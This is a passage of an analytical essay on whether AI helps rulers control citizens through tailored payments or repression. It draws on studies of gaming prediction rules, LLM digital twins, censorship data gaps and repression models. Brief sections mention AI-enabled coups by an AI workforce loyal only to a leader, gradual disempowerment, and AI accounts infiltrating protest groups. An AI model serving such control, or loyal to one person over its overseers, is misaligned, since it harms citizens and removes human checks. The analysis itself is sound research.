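Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, studied the problem with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Their app recorded over 1,000 measures of how each person used the phone. In the early weeks they paid random amounts for single habits, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call, to see how easily people could change each habit. They estimated that an offer of 1 cent per action would lead a typical person to send about 29 more texts in a week, but to make only two more calls or receive about one more.

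They then built rules to predict personal traits such as income. A standard rule for a single habit has the form *a* + *bx*, where *x* is how often a person does something and *b* is its weight. The statistician chooses *a* and *b* to bring the result as close as possible to the person's true trait. But once the result decides a payment, each extra action is worth *b* to the person. If *c* measures how hard the habit is to change, people change it by *b*/*c*, and the app records *x* + *b*/*c* instead of *x*.

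The standard rule for income took away 0.395 cents for each text sent, and *c* for texts was 0.035, so a typical person who knew this would send 0.395 / 0.035, or about 11, fewer texts a week. The rule could allow for this if everyone responded the same way, but some people found it about twice as easy as others to change their habits. The payments therefore partly rewarded skill at gaming the app.

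Björkegren and colleagues' robust rule chooses *a* and *b* so that *a* + *b*(*x* + *b*/*c*) comes closest to the truth. It allows for how people will respond and gives less weight to habits they can change easily. For income, the penalty for each text sent fell from 0.395 to 0.107 cents, while the reward for each call made fell only from 0.625 to 0.542 cents.

Finally, they offered participants up to 1,000 shillings, about 10 dollars, if the app guessed that they had a certain trait, such as a high income. Some participants saw the formula and others did not. The table shows the typical gap between what the app paid people and what their true traits should have earned them, over all the traits:

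| | Formula hidden | Formula shown |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust rule | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Showing people the formula made the standard rule 23 per cent less accurate. When people could see the formula, the robust rule's error was 11 per cent smaller than the standard rule's. For income alone, its error was 5 per cent smaller, which could be due to chance.

Phone habits explained only about 3 per cent of the differences in income between participants. Björkegren and colleagues put this down to a small sample of fairly similar people observed for a short time. The robust rule cannot add information missing from the phone data, so it mainly kept a weak prediction from getting much weaker.

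Secrecy was a cheaper way to help the app. Participants who knew the goal but not the formula did not clearly change their habits in the direction the formula rewarded. But secrets leak, especially when a lot of money depends on them. Björkegren and colleagues' *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an earlier version of the paper, cites research on Colombia, where local officials learned the formula for welfare eligibility. The manipulation that followed was worth about 7 per cent of the national health and social security budget.

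Lenders and websites often respond by updating their software with fresh data, and people then adapt to the new version. In Björkegren and colleagues' simulations, about four rounds of updating worked nearly as well as the robust rule, but further rounds made the predictions worse.

Citizens who wanted a ruler's money would try to look discontented, as some petitioners in China do, while those who feared arrest would try to look loyal. A ruler who used one secret score to choose both whom to pay and whom to watch would leave people unsure whether to look discontented or loyal, and would discourage many from seeking a payment.

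### Predicting lives and answers

A government's files may contain much more information about a person than a few weeks of phone data, but a long record does not guarantee a good forecast. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues showed this in 2020 with the Fragile Families Challenge. They gave research teams nearly 13,000 pieces of information about 4,242 American families, collected between a child's birth and the age of nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted.

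The best of the 160 teams explained only about a fifth of the differences in grades and in material hardship, and about a twentieth of the differences in the other outcomes. A simple model using four facts, such as the mother's education and how the child was doing at nine, predicted almost as well as the best entries. The teams also tended to fail on the same families whatever method they used, which suggests that the data lacked the information needed to predict those families' outcomes.

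Language models, the software behind chatbots, can use material that those teams could not, such as a person's own account of their life. In a study published in 2024, Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each, then had a language model use each transcript to answer a standard social survey as that person would. The model matched about 69 per cent of the participants' answers. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched 81 per cent of their own earlier answers, so the model was about 85 per cent as accurate as the participants themselves. A model given only facts such as age, sex, race and political leaning was 71 per cent as accurate.

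The share of answers that software predicts correctly can overstate how well it predicts individuals, because people agree about many things. If 70 per cent of people give the same answer to a question, software that always gives that answer is right 70 per cent of the time without using any information about individuals. This measure is even more misleading for rare acts. If one citizen in 1,000 protests, a forecast that nobody will protest is 99.9 per cent accurate but identifies none of the protesters.

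Peng, Gui and colleagues ran a harder test in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025). They gave a language model each participant's answers to hundreds of earlier questions and compared its predictions with what the same people did in 19 new studies. The average correlation over 164 outcomes was only about 0.2, which would correctly place about 56 people in 100 in the upper or lower half of the group. The detailed personal data helped the model rank people against one another but hardly improved its predictions of each person's exact answers. The model was also more accurate for political moderates than for people at the extremes, who include the opponents a ruler worries about most.

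Models have improved since 2025, so a ruler could probably predict individuals better today. But no forecast can reliably match answers that people change within two weeks. The participants in both studies also had no reason to fear the researchers they were answering.

### What frightened people leave out of the data

Software learns to predict a trait from data on people whose trait is already known. Togo had a poverty survey, and the Nairobi participants reported their incomes when they joined. Rulers rarely have such data on loyalty. Arrest records and lists like Maisanta cover only people who have already acted, and arrests also depend on whom the police chose to watch. A loyalty survey would not fill the gap, because frightened people lie about their preferences, and software trained on their answers would predict who claims to be loyal.

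The political scientist Eddie Yang argues that fear also makes the software that rulers use for control less accurate. The software learns to recognise dissent from examples. When a government punishes dissent, people stop expressing it and censors delete much of what remains, so the software has fewer examples and gets worse at recognising it. Yang calls this the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma", and Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) reprints Yang's summary of it.

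Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023) describes how Yang tested this. Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, and scored them with software that a Chinese social media company used to judge political sensitivity. The software was less accurate when there had been more censorship and repression beforehand. According to a 2026 commentary by the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, the AI tools that now censor WeChat, Weibo and Douyin have the same weakness.

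The gap matters most in a crisis. Suppose a joke about a minister appears in 5,000 posts a year where people speak freely, but in only five where they are afraid. Software trained on the five posts has had little chance to learn what the joke means. If the minister then causes a disaster, 50,000 people may post the joke in a day. Molly Roberts, who studies Chinese censorship, makes this point about Yang's work in an interview with Truex, in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*.

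Data from freer countries can fill part of this gap, and Yang notes in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* that they already help the AI that authoritarian governments use for repression. A language model trained on exile newspapers and foreign social media can recognise a complaint about a minister without local examples, so Yang's result probably applies less to today's models than to the older software in the test. But foreign data cannot show which citizens of a particular country secretly dislike their ruler.

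A government that insists on domestic models may bring back some of the problem. Pan, who studied Dibao, told Truex that Chinese online text is censored before any model learns from it. Roberts said that DeepSeek, a Chinese model, refused some questions about Chinese legal documents and got others wrong.

Truex asked whether a government could work out what message would calm a particular person at the right moment. Roberts replied that studies of individually tailored messages had not found large effects so far, though such messages might matter for a few very important people. Money may work better than messages, but the studies give reason to doubt that knowing a lot about people makes it easy to change what they do.

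### Records that are harder to fake

Yang's argument is strongest for what people say in public. It is weaker for private messages, purchases and contacts, because people keep phoning their relatives and paying their rent whatever they think of the government. These habits can be hard to change, especially when other people have to cooperate. Björkegren and colleagues' 2026 appendix lists the cost of changing 64 phone habits. Changing how many different people you text was about 170 times as costly as changing how many texts you send.

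Such records could help a ruler estimate part of a person's acceptance price. Debts and spending show how much 50 dollars would matter to someone, and a poor woman with a loan to repay will often accept less than a rich woman. Contacts show who knows an organiser and so might follow them into a protest. Private messages may contain opinions that people hide in public.

They are much weaker evidence of the other part of the price, such as the shame of letting friends down. Two women with the same debts and the same friends may need very different sums to stay at home. Software can find people whose records resemble those of known petitioners, but it has little data on people who have kept their anger to themselves.

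People also change their habits once they learn that someone is watching. They can talk face to face, pay in cash or borrow a phone. The records are incomplete even when nobody is hiding. In Togo, 27 per cent of the people who registered for the rural programme used a number that had no recent phone records, probably because they had bought a new SIM card or rarely used the registered one.

A ruler who pays for something he can see, such as turning up to work during a strike, can check whether people complied without predicting anything. Staying away from a protest is harder to verify. Phone location is an imperfect check, because a ruler who paid everyone whose phone stayed at home would also pay protesters who left theirs behind.

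## Payment or force: what the cases imply for AI

The table compares what each payer knew about individuals, how the payer set and enforced the offer, what this cost and what went wrong.

| Case | What the payer knew | How the payer set the offer | How the payer enforced it | Cost | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZipRecruiter, 2015 | 12 answers about each employer | Model of how employers responded to random prices | Ordinary sale | Almost nothing per extra customer | Fear of ill will led managers to cap prices |
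| Peru, 1998–2000 | Tapped calls, hidden cameras, face-to-face talks | Haggling, starting from the person's salary | Monthly payments, receipts, tapes | About $3.5 million a month | A bookkeeper took a tape |
| Venezuela's Maisanta list | Who had signed a petition | No offer | Any public office could look up a name | Perhaps 3.4 per cent of GDP | The list showed nothing about people who had kept quiet |
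| Venezuela's Homeland Card | Benefits, bank transfers, whether people voted | Same benefit for whole categories | Fear of losing food | Food boxes for most households | Officials could not see how people voted |
| Dibao in China | What block captains heard | Local officials' judgement | Home visits | Several hundred yuan a month in one case | Neighbours resented the payments |
| Rongcheng's points | Official records, neighbours' reports | Published list, the same for everyone | Lost points and public jobs | About 420 yuan a year for a top scorer, plus a check-up | Rewards too small to move most residents |
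| British benefit sanctions | Missed meetings, job searches | Published rules | Stopped allowance | One missed meeting can cost a claimant £459 | Many people left the benefit without a recorded wage |
| Arkansas Medicaid | Monthly online reports | One rule for everyone | Lost insurance | 18,000 adults lost cover | No clear change in employment |
| Togo's Novissi | Phone records | Software estimated poverty | Nothing to enforce | About 10 dollars a fortnight each | The rural programme missed 53 per cent of the poor |

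Most of these payers knew what people had done but not what those people would accept. Montesinos and ZipRecruiter came closest to knowing individual prices, and both learned by making offers and watching the responses.

Governments that dealt with very large numbers of people usually gave everyone the same benefit and singled out individuals only when taking something away. An official can withdraw a benefit with only a record that someone broke a rule, but tailoring one requires an estimate of what the recipient would accept. Dibao is an exception, because Chinese officials did choose individuals to reward, but each neighbourhood committee had to know only its own residents.

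Bargains held best when the payer could see whether people kept them. Montesinos could read a tabloid's front page and count votes in Congress, while Venezuelan officials knew who had voted but not how. The table probably understates how well individual payments work, because researchers learned about Montesinos only after his bribes became a scandal, and a ruler whose payments stayed secret would leave no such record.

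### Does better information favour force?

Xu found that Chinese counties with better surveillance spent more on the police and less on welfare than other counties. In *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, Dragu and Lupu (2020) give a more general reason to expect rulers to use new technology for force. In their model, a government chooses how much effort to put into preventive repression (monitoring and disrupting opponents before they organise), and an opposition group chooses how much to put into organising. Technology makes both easier, since phones help activists find one another and help the police find the activists.

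In a simple model, let *r* be the chance that the government stops the group early, and *p* the chance that a group which survives brings the government down. The government then falls with probability *p*(1 − *r*). Suppose holding power is worth 1, repression lowers the government's payoff by *ar*²/2, and organising lowers the opposition's by *bp*²/2, so *a* and *b* measure how burdensome each activity is. The government does best with *r* = *p*/*a*, and the opposition with *p* = (1 − *r*)/*b*. Together these give *r* = 1/(1 + *ab*) and *p* = *a*/(1 + *ab*).

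| | Government stops the group early | Surviving group succeeds | Government falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both activities expensive (*a* = 2, *b* = 2) | 20 per cent | 40 per cent | 32 per cent |
| Only organising gets cheaper (*a* = 2, *b* = 1) | 33 per cent | 67 per cent | 44 per cent |
| Only repression gets cheaper (*a* = 1, *b* = 2) | 33 per cent | 33 per cent | 22 per cent |
| Both get cheaper (*a* = 1, *b* = 1) | 50 per cent | 50 per cent | 25 per cent |

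Dragu and Lupu prove that, for a wide range of costs, repression rises even when the technology helps only the opposition. A government that expects more organising has more reason to stop it early. The government's chance of losing power can rise or fall. They expect fewer large opposition movements, and they warn that a drop in violence against protesters may only mean that governments are preventing protests.

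The government in this model cannot pay anyone. Suppose it could offer a benefit that people would lose by organising, and that this raised *b* from 1 to 2. When both activities are cheap, the government would gain about 0.10, so it would spend up to a tenth of the value it places on power to provide the benefit. If repression cost twice as much, the gain would be about 0.20. In this example, cheaper repression halves the most the government would spend on the benefit but does not reduce it to zero.

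A government that could detect all dissent might not have to punish anyone. In *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship*, Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest (2025) model citizens who weigh the discomfort of silence against the risk of punishment. If the authorities notice every act of dissent and threaten a penalty worse than the most outspoken citizen's discomfort at staying silent, everyone keeps quiet. This is the extreme case of the cost advantage that Oliver described for threats, and it requires perfect surveillance and a threat that everybody believes.

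### Who makes the arrests

Threats are believable only if somebody will carry them out. Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that AI lets rulers see much more, but that they still need people to enforce their orders, and those people can shirk, defect or disobey.

Iran shows the difference between detecting disobedience and enforcing the law. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes how the government installed AI cameras to detect women who broke the hair-covering law. Women kept defying it, and in January 2026 millions of people protested across all 31 provinces. The government survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

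Payments are easier to carry out than force, because a transfer to someone's phone doesn't depend on a policeman's willingness to hurt anyone. A ruler who doubts that his police will obey therefore has a reason to prefer payment, even if he knows exactly whom to arrest.

AI might also make the police and other officials more obedient. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, summarises a joint article with the security expert Bruce Schneier, which argues that rulers can use AI either to watch their subordinates or to replace them. China's Zero Trust system compared records in more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to abandon it in 2019 under pressure from the officials it monitored. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, argues that civil servants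 can resist abuses because politicians can't fully observe what civil servants do, and that AI is removing this limit.

Some governments are trying to replace officials with AI. The prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced this year that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, would take over half of federal government operations within two years. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that leaders could have an AI workforce loyal only to them. But officials' refusal matters most in work such as making arrests, which is very different from processing permits.

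Gunitsky points out that automation also creates a new dependence on the engineers who run the systems. They could delay an alert or change whom the software flags without the ruler noticing. After IT specialists began leaving Russia in 2022, the government gave tech workers deferments from conscription and subsidised their mortgages. It offered these benefits to the whole profession because it couldn't know in advance which engineers it would need. Rulers who rent AI from abroad depend on foreign governments too. In June 2026 a US export order barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company shut both models off for everyone until the government lifted the order on 30 June.

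Using force against the public therefore requires paying the people who apply it. If AI makes a few hundred engineers indispensable, they are the most likely targets for individually tailored payments, much as television owners were in Peru.

Governments also differ in how many helpers they already have. Carrozza and colleagues note that China's control still rests on neighbourhood committees, local officials and community police stations. They think AI will help new autocracies more than established ones, because a government that could never have built China's system can now buy parts of it ready-made. These packages supply cameras and software, but the government must still find people to visit households.

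### Does it favour payment?

The same information can help a ruler pay people. The study of 65 authoritarian regimes linked AI surveillance to less universal welfare and more benefits for political supporters. Software can now do much of the work that limited Montesinos to paying a few dozen people.

In the earlier example of 1,000,000 citizens, a ruler who offers everyone the same amount overpays by 32 million dollars in total. If officials could learn each person's acceptance price in a three-hour interview, at 20 dollars an hour, the interviews would cost 60 million dollars, so overpaying would be cheaper. An AI agent that could conduct the interviews for 1 dollar a person would cost 1 million dollars. Even if it could only sort people into four price bands, the ruler would save 24 million dollars on payments. AI may therefore help a ruler more by lowering the cost of bargaining than by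 predicting prices from records.

AI agents could also check each month whether people had kept their side of the bargain, a job that used to require an official or a block captain.

To learn about conduct that leaves no official record, an AI agent might join private conversations. *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (Ball, 2026) describes a hypothetical scenario in which the FBI runs hundreds of AI-powered accounts that spend months building a posting history. The accounts then join the private groups where people plan protests, and they report the meeting places and times. The same accounts could notice which members were wavering and what worried them, which phone records don't show.

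But a ruler who learns that a woman is angry and in debt can use this to pay her or arrest her, and she can't know which he will do. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems that governments use for surveillance, policing and similar purposes, from American number-plate cameras to a Russian system called Sfera. They found features that help authoritarian control in both democracies and autocracies, such as giving administrative data to the police, and human checks that fail because staff don't follow them.

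People who suspect this will tell a government's agent as little as they can. They would also hide their willingness to accept a low price, because revealing it would lead to lower offers later (the ratchet effect), and they would hide it more carefully if the agent stored every answer. Cheap conversation solves the ruler's staffing problem but not the one Wintrobe described, which is that people who fear a ruler or want his money don't tell him the truth.

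### What weakens a bargain with one person

Individual payments also give people reasons to compare notes, and to refuse together.

**Exposure.** Montesinos's bookkeeper started the scandal with a single tape. A system that bargained with a million people would need fewer human insiders but would keep all its records together, so one thief could reveal every bargain. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment, describes AI as a tool of repression that has also helped activists hold governments to account, and judges that autocrats now find it much harder to hide corruption. But a politician filmed taking cash today could claim that the video was an AI fake, whereas Kouri had to claim that the cash was a loan.

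Individual pricing saves money only while people don't know what others get. Suppose the 800,000 citizens whose prices range evenly from 0 to 80 dollars talk in groups, and everyone in a group insists on the same payment as its most expensive member. In random groups of *k* people, the average payment rises to 80 × *k*/(*k* + 1) dollars.

| People who compare offers | Total payments | Share of the saving lost |
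|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 32 million dollars | None |
| Pairs | 42.7 million | A third |
| Groups of four | 51.2 million | Three fifths |
| Groups of nine | 57.6 million | Four fifths |

A family comparing payments over dinner could thus cost the ruler more than a large prediction error. AI could also make such comparisons easier. Page (2026) argues in *AI and democracy* that AI spreads knowledge cheaply, which helps consumers deal with companies and could help citizens check what politicians tell them. Citizens' own AI agents could collect offers, as Instacart's shoppers did with screenshots. A ruler could ban such tools or punish people who talk about their payments, but he would then need the police again to enforce those rules.

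**Collective refusal.** Daymude and colleagues simulated 100,000 people under an authority that makes small random changes to its policy and keeps those that leave it better off. In one run, the authority began with strict rules but lacked the surveillance and penalties to enforce them. Punishing nearly everyone would have taken a lot of resources, so it relaxed its rules until it allowed all dissent. It then gradually tightened them while raising penalties, and people gave way little by little. The authority's success depended heavily on how willing people were to bear punishment early on.

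The simulation leaves out payment, but its logic also applies to a benefit whose conditions gradually get stricter. The government may not yet be ready to cut off everyone who refuses the first political condition. Each later condition seems minor compared with those people have already accepted. The ruler can also use divide-and-conquer offers to break up a group that refuses.

Rules like Progresa's prevent individually targeted cooptation by forbidding officials to choose whom to reward, however good their data. They protect people only if somebody can enforce them. Moscow's metro cameras identified Nikolay Glukhin after he staged a one-man protest in 2019. The European Court of Human Rights, which Russia did not control, still had jurisdiction over his case in 2022. It ruled in his favour in 2023, but Russia had already stopped recognising the court.

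Nagawa argues that the laws protecting civil servants also need updating for an age of data. An official who refuses to cut off a critic's benefits can obstruct control through payment, just as a policeman who refuses to shoot can obstruct control through force.

### When the software picks the wrong person

Mistakes limit both payment and force, but they don't harm the ruler equally. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe an "autocrat's calibration dilemma". Predictive software gives each person a score, and somebody must choose how high a score counts as a risk. Lowering that threshold catches more opponents but also flags more innocent people.

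In their example, software scans 1,000,000 people, 10 of whom are real threats. Suppose it is right about 99 per cent of each group. It will probably flag all 10 threats, but it will also flag 1 per cent of the other 999,990, or about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one flagged person in 1,000 is a threat.

Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude that no amount of processing power can change this. That is too strong, because better software lets the ruler raise the threshold without missing many opponents. The table assumes that the scores for threats and for everyone else follow bell curves of equal width.

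| Software | Real threats flagged, out of 10 | Innocent people flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Right about 99 per cent of each group | 10 | 10,000 |
| The same software, higher threshold | 9 | 1,000 |
| The same software, higher threshold still | 8 | 100 |
| As accurate as Togo's phone records were for rural poverty | 8 | 540,000 |

Targeted arrests would be practical if prediction were as good as in the first three rows. The studies of prediction have achieved results closer to the last row, where the police would investigate more than half the population. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that software is much better at recognising a known suspect than at finding unknown ones. This may be why the Golden Shield worked from a watch list.

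A second check by humans would also remove many errors, but only if it used information that the first lacked. If an officer needed two hours for each of the 10,000 files, the work would occupy about ten officers for a year. A government could easily afford this for one scan, but weekly scans would require about 500 officers.

Now suppose the ruler skips the second check. Paying all 10,000 people 50 dollars each would waste about 500,000 dollars. Arresting them at 2,000 dollars each would cost 20 million dollars and make enemies. If one in 100 of the wrongly arrested became a threat, the ruler would have removed 10 threats and created 100. The arrests reduce the number of threats only if fewer than one in 1,000 of the innocent people turn against him. With the threshold that flags 100 innocent people and 8 threats, the arrests reduce the number of threats if fewer than 8 of the 100 turn against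 him.

Payment has another advantage when prediction is weak, because the people it works on are more common than real threats. The ten real threats would probably not settle for 50 dollars, but waverers might. If 30,000 of the 1,000,000 people are waverers, software that correctly classifies 99 per cent of waverers and 99 per cent of everyone else flags 29,700 waverers and 9,700 others, so about three in four payments go to waverers. Payment may therefore be the better choice when prediction is weak, and force when it is strong.

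One objection is that mistaken arrests also frighten people, which a ruler may want. Anastasopoulos and Lian agree that rulers gain when people think the software sees everything, but call this a bluff that can collapse when people see the software fail. During the pandemic, China gave each person a green, yellow or red health code that determined where they could go. In 2022 officials in Henan province reportedly turned the codes of bank depositors red to keep them from travelling to a protest about their frozen savings. Protests against the Covid rules spread across the country that November, and on 7 December the government abruptly loosened the rules.

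Anastasopoulos and Lian see this as "threshold whiplash", in which a government tightens control until people rebel and then hastily relaxes it. The evidence for that is mixed. People were angry mainly about the lockdowns, and the government was also under economic strain. The Henan case involved no prediction error, since the officials knew exactly whom they wanted to stop.

Payments can make enemies too, as Dibao did among recipients' neighbours. Robodebt showed that mistakenly withdrawing a benefit is more like a wrong arrest than a wrong payment. A ruler who gives everyone a benefit and uses software to decide who loses it should therefore expect the software's errors to make enemies, even though he thinks of the benefit as a payment.

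### Will rulers still need their citizens?

Citizens can bargain because they have something to withhold, such as work, taxes or quiet. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that AI could make much of this worthless. They compare AI with oil. A government that lives on oil money depends less on taxing healthy, educated workers, so it has less reason to invest in them. Governments and companies that get their work from AI could lose that reason too.

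Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue more broadly in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that states, economies and cultures serve people partly because they need people to take part in them. If AI replaces people one task at a time, these institutions could stop responding to human wishes without anyone planning it. The article *Democracy Dies in Data Centers* likewise warns that replacing human labour would concentrate wealth and leave civil society less able to resist.

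Suppose a railway strike costs a ruler 100 million dollars a week. He would pay up to that much to end it a week sooner, and he can't jail the drivers without stopping the trains himself. If software can run nine trains in ten, the strike costs him 10 million a week and jailing the drivers costs him little more, so he has less reason to pay them or to avoid force.

Oil states are evidence against the bleakest version of this argument. Several Middle Eastern governments that don't depend on their citizens' taxes still give them generous welfare, because they need them to stay quiet even when they don't need their work. But Gandhi and Przeworski found that rulers who could rely on mineral revenue allowed fewer political parties. Citizens of such states may get money but no say in government, and the ruler can cut the payments when he feels safe.

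If AI made governments much richer, rulers might also lose interest in tailoring payments. A universal benefit that takes 6 per cent of a government's revenue would take only 2 per cent if revenue tripled. A ruler that rich might overpay everyone, since a universal benefit needs no predictions, provokes less envy and gives people no reason to look dangerous.

This argument depends on the ruler still fearing a crowd. If machines could replace police as well as workers, citizens could no longer threaten him with protests or strikes. He could then stop paying people without having to arrest many of them. Whether machines can do police work therefore matters even more to this argument than to the choice between payment and force.

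Citizens will have AI too. Molly Roberts told Truex that people had expected social media to be good for democracy, but that both organisers and repressive governments used it, and that AI would probably be similar. Equal access may still favour the government. In the simple version of Dragu and Lupu's model, halving both sides' costs cut the government's chance of falling from 32 to 25 per cent.

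Existing institutions may matter more. Norway was already a stable democracy when companies found large amounts of oil there in 1969, and it has continued to spend heavily on its citizens while saving much of the oil money for later generations. Drago and Laine therefore want to strengthen democratic institutions and spread AI widely before people lose their economic importance. Norwegians won the vote when the state still needed their taxes and labour, and people who have neither to withhold would find it much harder to win the vote.
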